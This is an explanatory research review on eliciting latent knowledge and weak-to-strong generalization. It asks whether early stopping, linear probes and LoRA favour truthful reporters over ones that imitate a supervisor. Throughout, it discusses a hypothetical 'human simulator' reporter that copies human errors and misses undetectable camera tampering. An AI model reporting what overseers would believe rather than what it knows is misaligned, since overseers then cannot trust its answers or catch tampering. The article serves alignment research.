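# Early stopping, small heads and parameter-efficient tuning as simplicity penalties on models trained to report what they know

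## How can a model trained on human answers learn the wrong thing?

Large neural networks usually acquire their abilities in two stages. During pretraining, a network learns to predict a large body of data, such as text or video, and builds internal representations of whatever helps it predict. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples with answers that people have supplied, so that it applies what it has learned to a task the developers have chosen. This works well as long as the people supplying the answers can tell which answers are correct. It may fail when the network represents facts that these people cannot check, because the answers then record what people believed, which may be false.

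A model trained on human answers can fit its training examples in at least two ways. It can report what it represents as true, or it can predict what its supervisors would have said. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, have proposed favouring truthful reporting by keeping the trained part of the model simple. They hope that reporting a fact the model already represents is simpler than predicting a person's opinion of it. Several common machine-learning techniques already keep the trained part simple, including stopping training early, training only a small output layer, and adjusting only a few parameters. Whether these techniques favour truthful answers is both a theoretical and an experimental question, and theorists and experimenters have worked with different set-ups.

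### The SmartVault

The theoretical set-up comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that houses a diamond and contains a vast array of sensors and actuators. In the right combination, these can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the owner leaves them to an AI system.

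The core of that system is the *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks a sequence of actions that leads to a good-looking future.

But the judgments depend on what people can see. Some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video then looks flawless, and people approve of it. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough search may find a way around any given set of sensors. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors as the search found ways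 around the existing ones.

They propose to use the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts what a compromised camera will show, its internal variables must contain information about the tampering. So they attach a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal representations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter truthfully answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

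The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge with confidence. The developers could let a weak AI operate the building, so that its actions are easy to follow and any tampering is clumsy. They would then ask people what happened and train the reporter to give the same answers. The reporter might then continue to answer truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same training record

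To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. The two nets may have different variables. A person may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's.

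A reporter that performs this mapping is a *direct translator*. In the example, it searches the points in space, finds the diamond, sets the human variable to the matching value and answers from that. A *human simulator* takes from the predictor only what a person would see: the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted remainder. It then reproduces the inference a person would draw from them.

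In an easy case, the weak AI leaves a door open and a robber carries the diamond off in full view of the camera. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator answers no because the predictor's variables place the diamond outside. The human simulator also answers no, because that is what a person would conclude from a video of an empty pedestal. The human label is no, so neither reporter incurs any loss (the quantity that training minimises, here a measure of disagreement with the labels). The same is true of clumsy tampering. If someone tapes a crooked photograph of the diamond over the lens, a person notices, and both reporters again answer no.

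In the next case, the full-strength system runs the building, and its search finds a plan that feeds the camera a perfect recording while the diamond leaves by another route. The direct translator still answers no, but the human simulator answers yes, because anyone watching that video would. Training could not have separated the two, since the training set left out cases like this because people could not label them. If the owner uses the simulator's answers to help select plans, the search is again pushed toward plans that fool the camera.

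The argument doesn't assume that the simulator wants to please people. The two reporters differ in which of the predictor's variables they read and what they compute from them. A simulator that draws the conclusions people would draw from the evidence they can see will miss what they miss, even if the predictor represents it.

### Why mistakes in the labels favour the simulator

If the labels contain no errors, as assumed so far, both reporters have the same loss. Which one training produces then depends on the training procedure's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

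A human simulator and a direct translator fit correct labels equally well, but systematic labelling errors favour the simulator. Suppose that people label 10,000 videos and get 100 of them wrong because they regularly overlook a certain kind of trick. A good human simulator reproduces those errors and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer in the 100 cases, so it has a higher loss, and a procedure that only minimises loss will favour the simulator. This applies to systematic errors, which follow from how people reason. If a labeller merely hits the wrong key, neither reporter can predict the mistake, so it raises the loss of both by about the same amount.

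Christiano and colleagues nonetheless treat label errors as secondary and discuss them in an appendix. They think there are promising ways to reduce or tolerate such errors, such as applying a loss only where a person is confident that an answer is worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or rechecking the few data points with an outsized influence on the result. An inductive bias in favour of the translator would also leave some margin for error. They don't know how large that margin can be made, but they expect it to grow as the reporter needs fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, the training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They worry more that training can produce the simulator even with perfect labels.

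Christiano and colleagues argue that better-informed labels do not remove the problem either. The labels could come from a person who planned the tampering, or from people who used AI assistants to understand the building. In each case, another bad reporter fits the improved labels by simulating a more thorough or better-informed person. It fails on whatever that person would still miss. They conclude that the training procedure itself has to favour the translator.

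### The weak-to-strong experiment

The argument so far is theoretical. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a version of the problem that researchers can test on existing models, with a small model in place of the human. They used models from the GPT-4 family that span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

The procedure has three steps:

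1. Make a supervisor. The experimenters fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for some task, then have it label examples that it has not seen. These answers, some of them wrong, are the *weak labels*. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, train the supervisor on one half and let it label the other.
2. Train the student. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. It receives no true labels at this stage.
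3. Train a ceiling model. They fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead, as an estimate of what it can do on the task when the supervision is good.

They then test all three models against true labels on fresh examples. To express how far the student has risen from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling, Burns and colleagues define the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

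If the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, one that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The PGR needs careful interpretation when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

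Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. They observed it in nearly every setting they tried, though to very different degrees. Across 22 language datasets, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it was usually around 10%. Any restriction on the student has to improve on these baselines to be useful.

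Training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, but the student can do better than the supervisor only where they disagree, so it isn't obvious that the PGR should be positive at all. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the weak labels, the student would reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and the PGR would be zero.

### How far the two set-ups match

Burns and colleagues present their experiment as a general empirical method for studying problems like eliciting latent knowledge, and its parts correspond roughly to the parts of that problem.

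| SmartVault | Weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|
| Predictor | The large model after pretraining |
| Reporter | The student's new output layer, plus whatever fine-tuning changes elsewhere in the model |
| Human labellers | The small supervisor model |
| Human answers | Weak labels |
| Direct translator | A student that answers from what it represents as true |
| Human simulator | A "supervisor simulator", i.e. a student that predicts the supervisor's answer |
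| Tampering that people cannot detect | Examples that the supervisor gets wrong |

The experiment matches the SmartVault case imperfectly. In the SmartVault, the predictor and reporter are clearly separate, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight in the student, changing the knowledge and the part that reports it together. Christiano and colleagues also assume correct training labels and worry about later cases unlike anything in training. In the experiment, the training labels themselves contain the supervisor's errors, and the test examples resemble the training examples. It is therefore arguably a better test of how a student copes with mislabelled data than of how it handles unfamiliar cases. Many of the tasks also probably appeared in some form in the models' pretraining text, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. This may make the relevant knowledge easier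 to draw out than knowledge that no human ever wrote down.

PGR alone also does not distinguish a translator from a simulator. In the example above, the supervisor gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and the student gets 30 wrong. All 30 may be mistakes copied from the supervisor, or some may be the student's own. Burns and colleagues therefore also measure how often the student and supervisor agree, with a separate measurement for the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

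The larger difference is the standard of success. Christiano and colleagues want a guarantee for the worst case. They treat their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation in which the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer although the model knows better. One such situation, however rare, is enough to reject the strategy. They require this because they fear that a method that works on AI of human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find another. Burns and colleagues measure average accuracy on a test set. A student with a PGR of 0.95 could still be wrong in just those few cases where someone has interfered with the camera. However, a breaker's counterexample does not show that any existing model behaves that way.

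### Three restrictions on the student

If both reporters fit the labels, we need another way to choose between them. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties, including ones on the reporter's complexity and on its computation. Burns and colleagues tried three common techniques that limit what a student can learn from its labels, although they did not set out to test those penalties.

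*Early stopping* ends training before the student fits its labels as closely as it could, usually when its score on held-out examples stops improving. Those examples also need labels, and where people cannot judge the answers, the only labels available are the supervisor's.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for a given input. The model's own weights stay frozen. For a yes-or-no question, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total exceeds zero.

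*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) changes the weights inside the model's layers, but the change to each weight matrix must have a small, fixed rank. Each change is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of nearly 16.8 million.

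## In what sense do these restrictions penalise complexity or computation?

Since both reporters can fit the training labels equally well, a procedure that is to prefer the direct translator has to take account of something other than the reporter's answers, such as its parameters or the computation it performs. Christiano and colleagues do this by adding a term to the objective:

total loss = label loss + c × penalty

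The developers choose the positive number c, which sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters fit the labels equally well, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small c is. If systematic labelling errors favour the simulator, the translator's penalty must be low enough to offset its higher label loss. In the earlier example of 100 mislabelled videos in 10,000, if the label loss is the fraction of labels that a reporter fails to match, it is 0.01 for the translator and zero for the simulator. With c at 0.1, the translator then has the lower total loss only if its penalty is more than 0.1 below the simulator's.

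### The two penalties proposed in 2021

A *complexity penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows with the information needed to specify the reporter. The argument for it is that a direct translator should take less information to specify than a human simulator. A human simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, including the person's concepts, the relationships between them, a procedure for drawing inferences and a way to extract from the predictor what the person would see. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. For example, the rule for locating the diamond does not have to include the knowledge that thieves want diamonds or that someone can cover a camera.

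Christiano and colleagues suggest widening this gap by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, or even for a single question. The translator then needs only a few rules, while the simulator still needs its whole model of the person. A trustworthy narrow reporter would also be useful beyond its own question, because developers could require a general reporter to match its answers.

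*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* names early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters) as techniques that might have this effect. It doesn't work out the details, because its authors expect one counterexample, in which translation is very complex, to defeat nearly all such techniques. They rely on ordinary regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to exclude arbitrary reporters. One example is a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". It consists of a correct reporter plus an exception, so it should take more information to specify than the correct reporter alone. The human simulator is not a correct reporter with something added, so it may not take more information to specify.

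A *speed penalty* is a training penalty that grows with the amount of computation the reporter uses to answer a question. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to work through the inferences of a person watching the video. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, and this advantage might grow with the size of the predictor, since there would be more inferences to reuse. Developers could also cap the reporter's computation instead of penalising it. As with complexity, Christiano and colleagues also describe situations in which the simulator would need less computation than the translator.

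Complexity and speed penalties can rank the same reporters differently. A translator that checks every point in space for the diamond has a short description, because it applies one rule everywhere. A complexity penalty therefore favours it over a reporter that stores people's answers to a million common scenes, whose description would have to include all those answers. A speed penalty reverses the ranking, because the translator may need a billion checks if the predictor represents a billion points, while the stored answers need only one lookup per question.

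In their sample code, Christiano and colleagues measure complexity by the sum of the reporter's squared parameters and speed by its running time. They regard the sum of squares as a rough stand-in that developers would have to adapt to the network's architecture. In a two-layer head, for instance, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's can change the sum without changing any answer. If the researchers had to build a reporter at short notice, they would train many, varying the definition of complexity and the balance between complexity and speed, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering.

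### What early stopping penalises

Early stopping adds no term to the objective, so it is not obviously a penalty, but for one simple kind of model its connection to a penalty is exact. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare early stopping with *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. Christiano and colleagues' sample code uses the same penalty, with c in place of α.

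Suppose that a model predicts each label as a weighted sum of features, such as a frozen network's activations, and that all its weights start at zero. A rotation of the features yields a set of components that gradient descent learns independently of each other. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how strongly the inputs vary along it. Let B be the weight on a component that best fits the labels, and b its current weight. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes b as follows:

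new b = b + ηλ(B − b)

Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap and leaves a fraction 1 − ηλ. After t steps, (1 − ηλ)^t of the original gap remains, so the model has learned this share of the best-fitting weight:

early stopping: 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

This assumes a step size small enough that ηλ stays below 1 for every component. Ridge regression, solved completely, gives the share

ridge: λ / (λ + α)

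Both shares are near 1 for components with large eigenvalues and near 0 for those with small ones. They are roughly equal when α is close to 1/(ηt), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching α is 0.1:

| Eigenvalue of the component | Share learned with early stopping | Share learned with ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
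| 0.01 | 10% | 9% |

No single value of α makes the two columns agree for every component. But Ali and colleagues prove that early stopping gives exactly the solution of a modified ridge regression, in which each component has its own penalty:

λ / ((1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1)

The equivalent ridge penalty is close to 1/(ηt) for components the model has barely begun to learn, and it falls towards zero as the eigenvalue grows. Early stopping therefore shrinks weak components about as much as ridge regression does, but it barely shrinks strong ones.

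They also bound how much this difference can reduce accuracy. When α matches the stopping time, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. If the developer chooses the best stopping time and the best α, the ratio of the two errors, each averaged over possible true weights, lies between 1 and 1.22. The proofs assume infinitely small training steps, but the results carry over to ordinary gradient descent if the steps are small enough.

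In this setting, then, a simple solution is one that relies on the directions in which the features vary most. Suppose one component of a student's features tracks the truth, another tracks the supervisor's systematic mistakes, and the labels depend on both. If the truth has eigenvalue 1 and the mistakes have eigenvalue 0.01, the student learns practically all of the truth and a tenth of the mistakes in 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, it has learned 63% of the mistakes. If the eigenvalues are swapped, a student stopped after 100 steps has learned practically all of the mistakes but only a tenth of the truth.

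The formulas for the learned shares hold whatever the labels are, but the 1.69 bound assumes that labelling errors average to zero and are uncorrelated between examples. A supervisor that is fooled by the same trick every time violates this assumption. Even where the bound applies, it shows only that early stopping does nearly as well as ridge, which may do badly.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to deep networks, since Ali and colleagues prove it only for least squares. They cite earlier work showing that early stopping and a squared-weight penalty perform comparably in kernel methods when both are well tuned. Kernel methods in effect fit a linear function of a very large set of fixed features. They also cite bounds on the difference between the two for strongly convex losses, meaning losses that curve upwards in every direction and so have a single minimum. Neither result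 covers fine-tuning a whole network, because its features change during training and its loss is not convex. If the weights move so little that the network's outputs change almost linearly with them, the formulas should still hold approximately, with distance from the pretrained weights replacing distance from zero. If the weights move further than that, the comparison with ridge is only an analogy.

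### What parameter counts leave out

Linear probes and LoRA restrict the student more directly, by reducing how many numbers training can set. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the counts are as follows:

| What training can change | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 weights + 1 constant | 4,097 |
| Rank-8 update to one square matrix | 2 × 4,096 × 8 | 65,536 |
| The full square matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

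The rank-8 update has 1/256 as many parameters as the matrix it modifies, but about 16 times as many as the probe. An adapter usually modifies many matrices. In a model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each, rank-8 updates to all of them would have 8,388,608 parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the probe. A probe and an adapter may therefore give different results just because the probe restricts the student far more.

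A complexity penalty is supposed to measure information, and a parameter count is only a rough proxy for that. The probe takes up 65,552 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, when stored at 16 bits per number, but it may have a much shorter description. If it reads only one activation, 12 bits are enough to identify that activation, and a few more can specify the weight and the constant.

The number of trainable parameters can also mislead in the other direction. Multiplying a matrix by 1.1 takes one number to describe, but the change generally has full rank, so a rank-8 adapter cannot make it. Early stopping does not alter the number of trainable parameters, since every weight remains trainable.

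The labels also limit how much information training can add. Anyone who has the pretrained model, the training program with its random seed, and the unlabelled inputs needs only the labels to reproduce the trained reporter. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits, even if training has adjusted billions of weights. That is fewer bits than the stored probe takes up. A parameter count describes the range of reporters that training could produce, but the one it does produce may have a much shorter description than the count suggests.

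### What the student can still compute

A linear probe on a frozen layer limits computation as well as information. It adds only about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions to the pretrained model's computation, so the probe itself cannot carry out a chain of inferences about what a person would conclude. Of the three restrictions, it is the closest to a speed penalty, although it works as a cap. It excludes slower reporters but does not rank those it allows, because every probe takes the same amount of computation to run.

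The cap may also exclude the translator. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that detects the diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's variables are equal. Suppose that each variable is 0 or 1 and that the model has not already computed the comparison. A probe that computes a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant would then need a positive total when they are equal and a total of zero or less when they differ. No choice of weights can achieve this, because the totals for the two equal cases (both 0 or both 1) always add up to the same number as the totals for the two unequal cases.

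Early stopping and LoRA limit only how the weights can change, so the model can still use the whole network to compute its answer. A small change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, and may be enough to make the output depend on a different computation that the network already performs. For example, if the network can already predict what a person would say, a small change might be enough to make it answer with that prediction.

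A running-time penalty does not help if the reporter is a classifier that passes each input once through a fixed number of layers. Christiano and colleagues point out that this penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. Such a classifier performs the same operations whether it translates or simulates, so the penalty is a constant that training cannot reduce. To limit the classifier's computation, developers have to change its architecture, for instance by giving the head fewer layers or by using a network whose parameters determine when it stops.

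Even a probe uses the predictor's computation without being penalised for it. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider penalising the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. They compare this to attaching a head at every layer of a network and preferring heads on earlier layers.

Suppose the predictor works through events in order, and a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips in view of the camera. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has represented it, whereas the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether a viewer will see a clue. The penalty on the reporter's own computation is still needed, because without it the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this proposal too, but the proposal still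 gives a reason to care which layer a probe reads.

### Simplicity relative to the pretrained model

All three restrictions take the pretrained model as given. Early stopping limits how far training moves the weights from their pretrained values, LoRA limits the rank of the change to them, and a probe can only combine activations that the model already computes. These restrictions roughly control *conditional description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a reporter given the predictor and its representations. If a language model has 4,096-dimensional activations and a direction in them separates true statements from false ones, a truth classifier needs only 4,097 additional numbers, one weight per dimension and a bias. A program that classified raw text without the model would have to include much of what the model has learned.

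Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, so for a new head that starts at zero, the penalty measures how much training has added. When weight decay is applied to every weight of a pretrained network, it also penalises what the network learned in pretraining, and it does not specifically favour solutions close to the pretrained model.

The restrictions thus favour concepts with high *salience*, meaning that a reporter can readily pick them out from the student's existing representations. The same restriction may favour different answers in two models that represent different things. The complexity argument counts a complete model of human reasoning towards the simulator's complexity. But a predictor that has learned to predict people's behaviour may already contain such a model, and Christiano and colleagues think the reporter would almost inevitably reuse it if developers trained the two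 together. The simulator's conditional description would then be much shorter than in the original argument.

### Evidence from the labels and the student's prior

EleutherAI, a research group that studies weak-to-strong generalization in open-source models, gives the penalties a Bayesian interpretation. In Bayesian inference, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its *prior* probability, assigned beforehand, multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

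−log(posterior) = −log(probability of the labels) − log(prior) + constant

The label loss comes from the probability of the labels, and the penalty comes from the prior. A squared-weight penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and a description-length penalty corresponds to a prior that halves with each additional bit.

On this reading, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics also predict the supervisor's mistakes. But the student's prior from pretraining favours the truth, so the student surpasses its supervisor where that prior outweighs the evidence from the labels.

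Suppose that the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples, and that the student compares the hypothesis that the labels follow the truth with the hypothesis that they follow the supervisor's heuristics. Each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the other. Each mistaken label then favours the heuristics by a factor of nine, or about 3.17 bits, which comes to about 634 bits over the 200 mistakes. The truth remains more probable only if, given the pretrained model, the heuristics take over 634 bits more to specify. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the required difference rises to about 6,340 bits, because the evidence for the heuristics grows with the number of labels while the prior stays the same.

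Training usually minimises the average label loss rather than the total, which complicates the comparison with c. Keeping c fixed while adding labels therefore strengthens the prior in proportion to the number of labels. To keep the same prior, developers have to reduce c as the dataset grows.

EleutherAI offers this as an analogy, and the equation does not determine which hypothesis the prior favours. The claim that the truth has the higher prior is an inference from the fact that students do surpass their supervisors. Whether the truth has the higher prior may depend on the supervisor, since representing the quirks of one particular small model is of little use to a large model, while representing what people believe is useful.

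A stronger penalty also doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to the truth, because it moves the student towards whatever is most salient in its representations. EleutherAI describes an extreme case in which developers repeatedly train a fresh copy of the student on the previous copy's answers. After many rounds, EleutherAI would expect the student to settle on whichever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the original labels.

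## Does stopping training early help, and can the right moment be found without true labels?

If a student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy on true labels should rise and then fall during training. This happens in the least-squares example when the truth lies along a strong component of the features and the mistakes along a weak one. Burns and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their language models by measuring students' accuracy on true labels throughout training.

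Burns and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from reward modelling. Using supervisors and students of many sizes, they trained each student on the weak labels for one epoch (a single pass through the data), in batches of 220 comparisons between chatbot replies.

The student's accuracy typically rose until the end of training when it was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the epoch. Stopping early therefore matters most when the student is far more capable than its supervisor, which is also the case that worries alignment researchers.

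### Learning the supervisor's mistakes without memorising examples

Overfitting usually happens when a network sees the same examples many times and memorises their labels, including wrong ones, which makes it less accurate on new examples. Memorisation can hardly explain a fall in accuracy within one epoch, when the student has not yet seen any example twice. The student has more likely learned a pattern in the wrong labels, such as the kind of question the supervisor gets wrong, and then makes the same kind of mistake on the test questions. Memorisation may also have contributed on the language tasks, where training lasted two epochs.

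The student's agreement with its supervisor supports this explanation. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions, a student that agrees with it on more than 60% must share some of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues also tracked agreement during training on three datasets, and often saw the student generalise well at first and then learn the supervisor's errors. When they replaced those errors with random ones, the student often improved throughout training.

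Large networks can also memorise random labels without getting worse at the rest of the task. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled images of cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their best test performance when they had fully memorised the random labels, and stopping early brought no visible gain. A supervisor's systematic mistakes recur on new questions, unlike the memorised car labels, which have little bearing on how a network classifies cats and dogs.

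More data usually reduces overfitting, but more weak labels can make the supervisor's mistakes easier to learn. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear regression in which the student trains to convergence on fresh examples labelled by its teacher. The student does best with an intermediate number of examples. The paper also cites large distillation experiments with language models, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger. Within a single epoch, each step uses new labels, so stopping halfway is the same as training on half the labels, apart from the learning-rate schedule.

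### What a perfectly timed stop would gain

Burns and colleagues estimated the most that early stopping could achieve by evaluating each student at the point in training when its accuracy on the true test labels was highest. They call this "cheating" because it requires labels that are supposed to be missing.

In reward modelling, stopping at the ideal moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points compared with training to the end. Plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there, so most of the gap would remain even with perfect timing. On the language tasks, stopping at the ideal moment gained about 15 points over training to the end and about 10 points over stopping at a point chosen with held-out weak labels. The weak-label method, which developers could use in practice, therefore gained about 5 points, a third of what was available. These figures are based on medians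 over all pairs of supervisor and student, including pairs with a small gap, where stopping early can help little.

The main results for the three kinds of task also differ in whether they already include early stopping:

| Task | Length of training | Early stopping in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 2 epochs | Yes, on held-out weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | No |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | No |

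The PGR on language tasks therefore includes whatever early stopping with weak labels contributed, but the PGR in reward modelling does not. A gain of about 5 points would explain only a small part of the difference between them.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal stop may also look slightly better than it is because the evaluations are noisy. Suppose a student's true accuracy stays at 70% and the experimenters test each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.4 points, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one that chance has raised. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, 1.4 points of accuracy equal 7 points of PGR. The real inflation should be smaller, since the checkpoints answer the same questions and mostly make the same mistakes.

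In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, and adding an ideal stop brought PGR to about 30–40%. The initial training was meant to make the relevant concepts more salient to the student, whereas stopping limits what the student learns from the labels. Since the gains add up, the two methods probably address different problems.

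### Why accuracy can fall after reaching its peak

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall in a setting simple enough to suggest a mechanism. Each synthetic example contains noise and two signals that indicate the correct label. Signals are either easy or hard, and a linear model can learn only the easy ones. Of the examples, 40% contain only easy signals, 30% only hard signals, and 30% one of each. The linear supervisor has to guess when both signals are hard, so it gets about half of those examples wrong, and its test accuracy was 85.1%. The student is a small two-layer network that can learn both easy and hard signals.

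With 20,000 weak labels, the student soon reached nearly perfect test accuracy. At that point, it matched its training labels only about as often as those labels were correct. It could do this because the supervisor labels the mixed examples correctly using the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from the same examples. With further training, the student matched more of its training labels and its test accuracy fell.

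Oh and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the fall happens because the correctly labelled examples hardly affect the gradient once the student fits them. On their account, the mislabelled hard examples then dominate the updates, and the student begins to forget the hard signals it had learned.

Accuracy did not fall in this way with less data. With 2,000 weak labels, the student was more accurate than its supervisor even after fitting the labels. With only 75, it fitted the labels and did about as well as its supervisor. Early stopping therefore mattered in only one of the three cases.

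They also ran a small test on handwritten digits, making some of the digits much fainter and surrounding all of them with noise. Trained for a fixed 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. They expected this pattern, but the standard deviation of the student's accuracy over five runs was between 1.2 and 4 points, so the smaller gain with 2,500 labels may be due to chance. The synthetic runs lasted thousands of epochs, so they illustrate how accuracy can fall but do not replicate the fall within one epoch that Burns and colleagues saw in large language models.

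Accuracy may also level off instead of falling. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias. If accuracy stays near that limit, the exact stopping point matters little.

### Why weak labels select the wrong checkpoint

When developers score checkpoints on held-out weak labels, they measure agreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor is wrong on a yes-or-no question, a student can gain the point only by copying the mistake.

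Suppose that a supervisor answers 70 of 100 held-out questions correctly, and that developers compare two checkpoints of its student:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the supervisor is right (70 questions) | 65 | 67 |
| Correct answers where the supervisor is wrong (30 questions) | 20 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 75% | 89% |

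The weak labels select the late checkpoint, although it is 10 points less accurate than the early one. The late checkpoint has copied 22 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, compared with 10 for the early one.

Holding examples out protects against memorisation, because a label memorised for one example doesn't help with another. But the student can still learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes, because the held-out labels contain them too. This may be why stopping on weak labels captured only a third of the available gain on the language tasks. In the least-squares example, the student went on learning the mistakes long after it had learned the truth. Its error on held-out weak labels would have kept falling throughout, giving no sign of when to stop.

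If the supervisor's errors are random, weak labels can still rank checkpoints correctly. With 30% random errors, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 85% agrees with the labels on 64% of questions on average, and one with a true accuracy of 75% agrees on 60%. More held-out weak labels would make the choice between them more reliable. If the errors are systematic, more labels would only give a more precise estimate of agreement with the supervisor, and the checkpoint that agrees most may not be the most accurate.

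The same problem affects every setting that controls a penalty's strength, including the rank of an adapter, the penalty on a probe's weights and the coefficient c. A less restricted student can usually match the supervisor more closely, so tuning on weak labels tends to select a higher rank or a smaller penalty than tuning on true labels would. Burns and colleagues also used weak labels to decide when to stop training their linear probes. If a restriction brings no gain when developers tune it on weak labels, it may be useless, or they may have made it too loose.

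### What could replace the missing labels

The simplest remedy is to keep a small set of examples with trusted labels and use it only to choose between checkpoints. A set of 100 would probably be enough to tell the two checkpoints in the table apart, but detecting smaller differences takes more labels. If one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, developers need about 1,000 true labels for a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error.

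This remedy requires someone who can label a representative sample of the questions that matter. In the SmartVault, people can't do that for tampering they can't detect. Even where experts can find the answer at great expense, a sample measures average accuracy and may miss a rare failure. If one plan in 10,000 involves undetectable tampering, a random sample of 1,000 plans will probably contain none.

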